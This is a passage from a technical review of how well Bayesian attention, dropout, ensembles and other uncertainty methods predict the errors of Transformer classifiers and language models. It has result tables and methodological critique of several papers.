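Vazhentsev and colleagues made both comparisons on text in 2022. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a pretrained Transformer with 110 million parameters, using six random seeds per experiment. The tasks were to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable (CoLA). The measure is the unnormalised area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

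| Method and score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, softmax confidence | 22.3 ± 8.1 | 17.9 ± 3.8 | 49.5 ± 3.7 |
| The same, trained with a penalty on confident errors | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 14.6 ± 2.1 | 57.0 ± 9.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, averaged confidence | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 43.0 ± 6.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, variance | 14.0 ± 1.2 | 12.9 ± 1.9 | 44.4 ± 4.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 14.2 ± 1.0 | 13.0 ± 1.9 | 45.1 ± 4.9 |
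| Ensemble, averaged confidence | 13.0 ± 2.6 | 12.1 ± 1.3 | 43.7 ± 4.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised layer | 13.4 ± 1.3 | 11.8 ± 1.3 | 40.1 ± 3.6 |

Sampling helped here. Averaging confidence over dropout samples reduced the area by 36% on MRPC, 22% on SST-2 and 13% on CoLA compared with the deterministic model. Results with averaged confidence, variance and mutual information differed by less than the variation between seeds.

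The penalty on confident errors, which changes only the training loss, gave nearly the same improvement as dropout on MRPC and SST-2 with a single run per input, but it made the result on CoLA worse. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's final representation lies from the nearest class of training examples, adjusted for how widely the examples spread in each direction. It also needs only one run, and it had the lowest area in the table on SST-2 and CoLA.

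The practical difference can be modest. On MRPC, sending the least certain 20% of cases to human experts raised accuracy from 88.4% to 96.0% with dropout and the penalty combined, 1.3 points higher than with plain softmax confidence. In labeling single words as names of people, places and so on, only the ensemble gave a clear improvement, and dropout gave none.

### KEP-SVGP

Chen and colleagues report more failure-prediction results than most papers on Bayesian attention. By default, they replace only the last attention layer with KEP-SVGP. Their image Transformers have seven layers and their text Transformers have one or two, and they trained each model five times. The table gives the AUROC for ranking errors. Chen and colleagues tested SGPA's failure prediction only on text.

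| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Film reviews | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.862 | 0.787 | 0.820 | 0.766 | 0.823 | 0.646 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.823 | 0.646 |
| SGPA | – | – | – | – | 0.828 | 0.642 |
| KEP-SVGP | 0.872 | 0.794 | 0.817 | 0.766 | 0.832 | 0.652 |
| Ensemble of deterministic models | 0.886 | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.789 | 0.835 | 0.670 |
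| Ensemble of KEP-SVGP models | 0.896 | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.788 | 0.836 | 0.679 |

KEP-SVGP ranked errors about one percentage point better than the deterministic model on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews. It was no better on CIFAR-100, clean or corrupted, and its lead on CoLA was within the variation between runs. SGPA was half a point better than the deterministic model on the film reviews and slightly worse on CoLA.

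The other measures make KEP-SVGP look better. CoLA's accuracy in this table is the Matthews correlation coefficient.

| Test set | Accuracy, deterministic | Accuracy, KEP-SVGP | AURC, deterministic | AURC, KEP-SVGP | FPR@95, deterministic | FPR@95, KEP-SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.649 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.692 | 0.697 | 0.151 | 0.145 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
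| CIFAR-100 | 0.528 | 0.550 | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.755 | 0.740 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.392 | 0.397 | 0.394 | 0.392 | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Film reviews | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.714 | 0.682 |
| CoLA | 0.269 | 0.305 | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.899 | 0.884 |

KEP-SVGP lowered AURC on every test set, but it was also more accurate on every one, and higher accuracy alone lowers AURC. The formula that links AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC separates the effect of accuracy from that of ranking. If the deterministic model had KEP-SVGP's accuracy but kept its own AUROC, that alone would produce about 70% of the improvement in AUGRC on CIFAR-10 and on the film reviews, and slightly more than the whole improvement on CIFAR-100, because KEP-SVGP's ranking was slightly worse there.

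KEP-SVGP's remaining advantage is a small gain in ranking errors on two datasets, and simpler methods achieve similar gains. Temperature scaling raised the deterministic model's AUROC to 0.866 on CIFAR-10 and 0.825 on CIFAR-100, where it exceeded KEP-SVGP's. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the last-layer Laplace approximation ranked errors slightly better than KEP-SVGP without changing the attention layers or the accuracy.

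The ensemble of five deterministic models beat a single KEP-SVGP model on all six test sets, but it required five training runs. An ensemble of KEP-SVGP models did better than the deterministic ensemble on clean data. On corrupted data the two ensembles performed about equally, though the deterministic one had a slightly lower AURC. Chen and colleagues don't report mutual information, so their results only compare models.

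### UAT-LITE

*UAT-LITE* keeps a fine-tuned BERT classifier and uses dropout to adjust its attention scores at test time. The abstract reports that this reduces ECE by an average of about 20%, relative to the original classifier, on MNLI, SST-2 and SQuAD 2.0, where the classifier has to decide whether a passage answers a question. The results in the paper show a smaller effect.

| Method | ECE, SQuAD 2.0 | ECE, MNLI | ECE, SST-2 | AURC, SQuAD 2.0 | AURC, MNLI |
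|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.3186 | 0.1446 |
| BERT with temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.3186 | 0.1441 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten runs | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.3150 | 0.1478 |
| UAT-LITE, ten runs | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.3177 | 0.1483 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.3177 | 0.1479 |

The average ECE falls 10%, from 0.107 to 0.096, but ECE rises on SST-2. *UAT-LITE* attributes the average improvement to its modified attention, because dropout at the same rates without the modification gave a worse average of 0.116. However, ordinary dropout with ten runs had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on all three datasets, and temperature scaling had a far lower one.

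UAT-LITE did not rank errors better either. Its AURC is worse than BERT's on MNLI and better by 0.0009 on SQuAD 2.0, where ordinary dropout improved it by four times as much. The paper emphasizes results at fixed thresholds, which can mislead because the models accept different shares of the inputs. At a threshold of 0.8 on MNLI, UAT-LITE accepts 50.3% of the inputs and gets 85.4% of them right, while BERT accepts 55.9% and gets 84.6% right. Interpolating between BERT's results at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 suggests that BERT would get about 85.7% right if it also accepted only 50.3%.

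The shifted test sets are more informative. HANS and ANLI contain sentence pairs designed so that the shortcuts classifiers learn from ordinary data fail. SNLI contains ordinary sentence pairs, and IMDb contains film reviews.

| Test set | Accuracy of BERT | AURC, BERT | AURC, Monte Carlo dropout | AURC, UAT-LITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.481 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| ANLI | 0.311 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.713 |
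| SNLI | 0.681 | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| IMDb | 0.828 | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

Ranking predictions at random would score about 0.519 on HANS and 0.689 on ANLI, which are BERT's error rates. All three methods did worse, so their wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than their right ones. A typical HANS pair is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The sentences share almost all their words, so a classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of agreement will be confidently wrong. Dropout removes random units from a network that learned this shortcut, but the reduced versions still follow it, so sampling them does not expose the confident errors it is meant to catch.

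On HANS, UAT-LITE answered "does not follow" more often without getting much better at distinguishing pairs where one sentence follows from the other from pairs where it does not. On the pairs where it does not follow, accuracy rose from 18% to 30% in the category based on shared words, and from 34% to 56% in one based on grammatical constituents. But overall accuracy in these categories changed by about two points at most, so accuracy must have fallen by roughly as much on the pairs where the sentence does follow.

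Under the milder shift between MNLI's two test sets, UAT-LITE's ECE was 0.040 on the new set, compared with 0.056 for BERT, 0.033 for ordinary dropout and 0.021 for temperature scaling. UAT-LITE took 1,427 milliseconds to process a batch instead of 63, about 23 times as long.

### Reading errors from fixed attention patterns

Attention patterns may contain evidence of errors even without randomness. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023) treat each attention matrix of a fine-tuned BERT as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as connections. They delete the connections from weakest to strongest and record when separate groups and loops of tokens appear and disappear. They also compute features that compare the graphs of two attention heads.

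A small network then turns these features into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. BERT itself stays fixed. For BERT's class probabilities $p$ and the true label $y$, written as a 1 for the right class and a 0 for the other, the training loss is

$$p'=s\,p+(1-s)\,y,\qquad L=-\sum_i y_i\log p'_i-\lambda\log s.$$

A low $s$ mixes the true label into the prediction, which lowers the loss most where BERT is wrong. The last term penalizes a low $s$, so the small network learns to give one only where the attention pattern suggests an error.

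The table shows how much accuracy rises as the least confident predictions are removed, measured as the area above the original accuracy. Higher is better. The last column gives results for distinguishing human-written from machine-written text.

| Score | CoLA, English | CoLA, Italian | CoLA, Russian | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.122 |
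| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.071 | 0.084 | 0.076 | 0.123 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Small network on BERT's hidden vectors | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Small network on attention graphs | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.139 |
| Perfect order | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 0.156 |

This supports part of the case for Bayesian attention, since how a model attends to a sentence seems related to whether its prediction is correct. But dropout barely improved on softmax confidence here, while a deterministic method using the same attention layers did much better. The comparison with hidden vectors suggests that the extra training on labels does not explain all of the gain.

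The size of the gain is uncertain. BERT misclassified about 79 of the 527 sentences in the English test set, and the results have no error margins. Kostenok and colleagues also selected the most informative features and pairs of heads from very many candidates. If they used the test sentences for that selection, the results are too favourable.

### Newer tests and language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the 2022 finding that softmax confidence is hard to beat. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, over three runs. They found the single deterministic model highly competitive for deciding which predictions to reject. Some methods beat it, but the choice of mathematical framework seemed to matter less than how the method built its ensemble. The same deterministic model was clearly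 worse than a deep ensemble and several other methods at detecting images very unlike ImageNet. A method's success in OOD detection is therefore poor evidence that it will find more errors.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that detectors based on distances between image features, including the Mahalanobis distance, were consistently worse than softmax confidence at finding errors. This conflicts with Vazhentsev and colleagues' results on text, so the value of such distances seems to depend on the data and the model. The paper's own method, CANARY, combines feature distances with softmax confidence. Across five networks and 385 combinations of network and distribution shift, it matched or improved on softmax confidence in all but a few cases, where it was only slightly worse. Its gains were largest for networks whose softmax confidence ranked errors poorly.

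A Bayesian method did predict failures better than softmax confidence in *ViLU* (2025), which tested CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, on 13 image datasets. A softmax over the similarities between CLIP's final representations of an image and the class names worked well without temperature scaling, but BayesVLM, which models uncertainty in those similarities, found errors more reliably. ViLU's own predictor, which learns directly from CLIP's mistakes, also did better than the softmax. Because BayesVLM models uncertainty in the similarities rather than in attention, its result is not evidence that random attention helps.

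There is less evidence on large language models. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) adds a Bayesian linear model of the hidden states to softmax confidence. The table compares softmax confidence with a simpler version of this method, which adds the raw hidden states instead of the Bayesian model.

| Language model | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, with raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|
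| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 |

The Bayesian model predicted failures significantly better than softmax confidence for every language model except Ministral, but only slightly better than the raw hidden states did. So most of the gain came from information inside the network that the softmax leaves out. The result for Qwen3-8B shows that softmax confidence can be a weak baseline.

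The main results for Bayesian adapters concern calibration. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, *Bayesian-LoRA* reduced the calibration error of one model's worked solutions from 12.2% to 5.8% and another's from 9.0% to 6.3%, with accuracy nearly unchanged. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* compares adapters for Llama-3.1-8B by accuracy, ECE and NLL. None of these measures isolates how well confidence separates errors from correct answers, so it remains unclear whether treating projection matrices as random helps find a language model's mistakes.

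### What a fair comparison needs

The models must have equal accuracy, or the comparison must separate accuracy from failure prediction. Subtracting the best possible AURC does not fully separate them, because the excess AURC still depends on accuracy, as Traub and colleagues point out. A more direct test would keep the deterministic model's predictions and use the Bayesian model only to score them, so that both methods rank the same errors. At a minimum, a paper should report both accuracy and AUROC.

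Most of these experiments lack a necessary control, the softmax confidence of the Bayesian network with the noise switched off. If this ranks errors as well as the confidence averaged over noisy samples, the gain over the deterministic model came from training. To show that sampling helps, mutual information would then have to rank errors better than the averaged confidence from the same samples. All the probabilities should be in 64-bit precision.

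UAT-LITE's 23-fold slowdown matters because a user could run several separately trained classifiers with the same compute, and these improved ranking in nearly every experiment that included them. KEP-SVGP adds much less overhead, since an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 31 seconds, compared with 30 for the deterministic model.

Several seeds are necessary because fine-tuning can produce very different confidence rankings between runs. On MRPC, the softmax results of Vazhentsev and colleagues had a mean of 22.3 and a standard deviation of 8.1. The seeds should vary training as well as sampling. *UAT-LITE* reports five seeds, but its deterministic results reuse one fine-tuned checkpoint, so their near-zero variation doesn't show how much results would differ between training runs. Adding seeds also doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by a small test set. With 79 errors among 527 sentences, an AUROC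 of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.026, more than twice KEP-SVGP's best improvement over the deterministic model.
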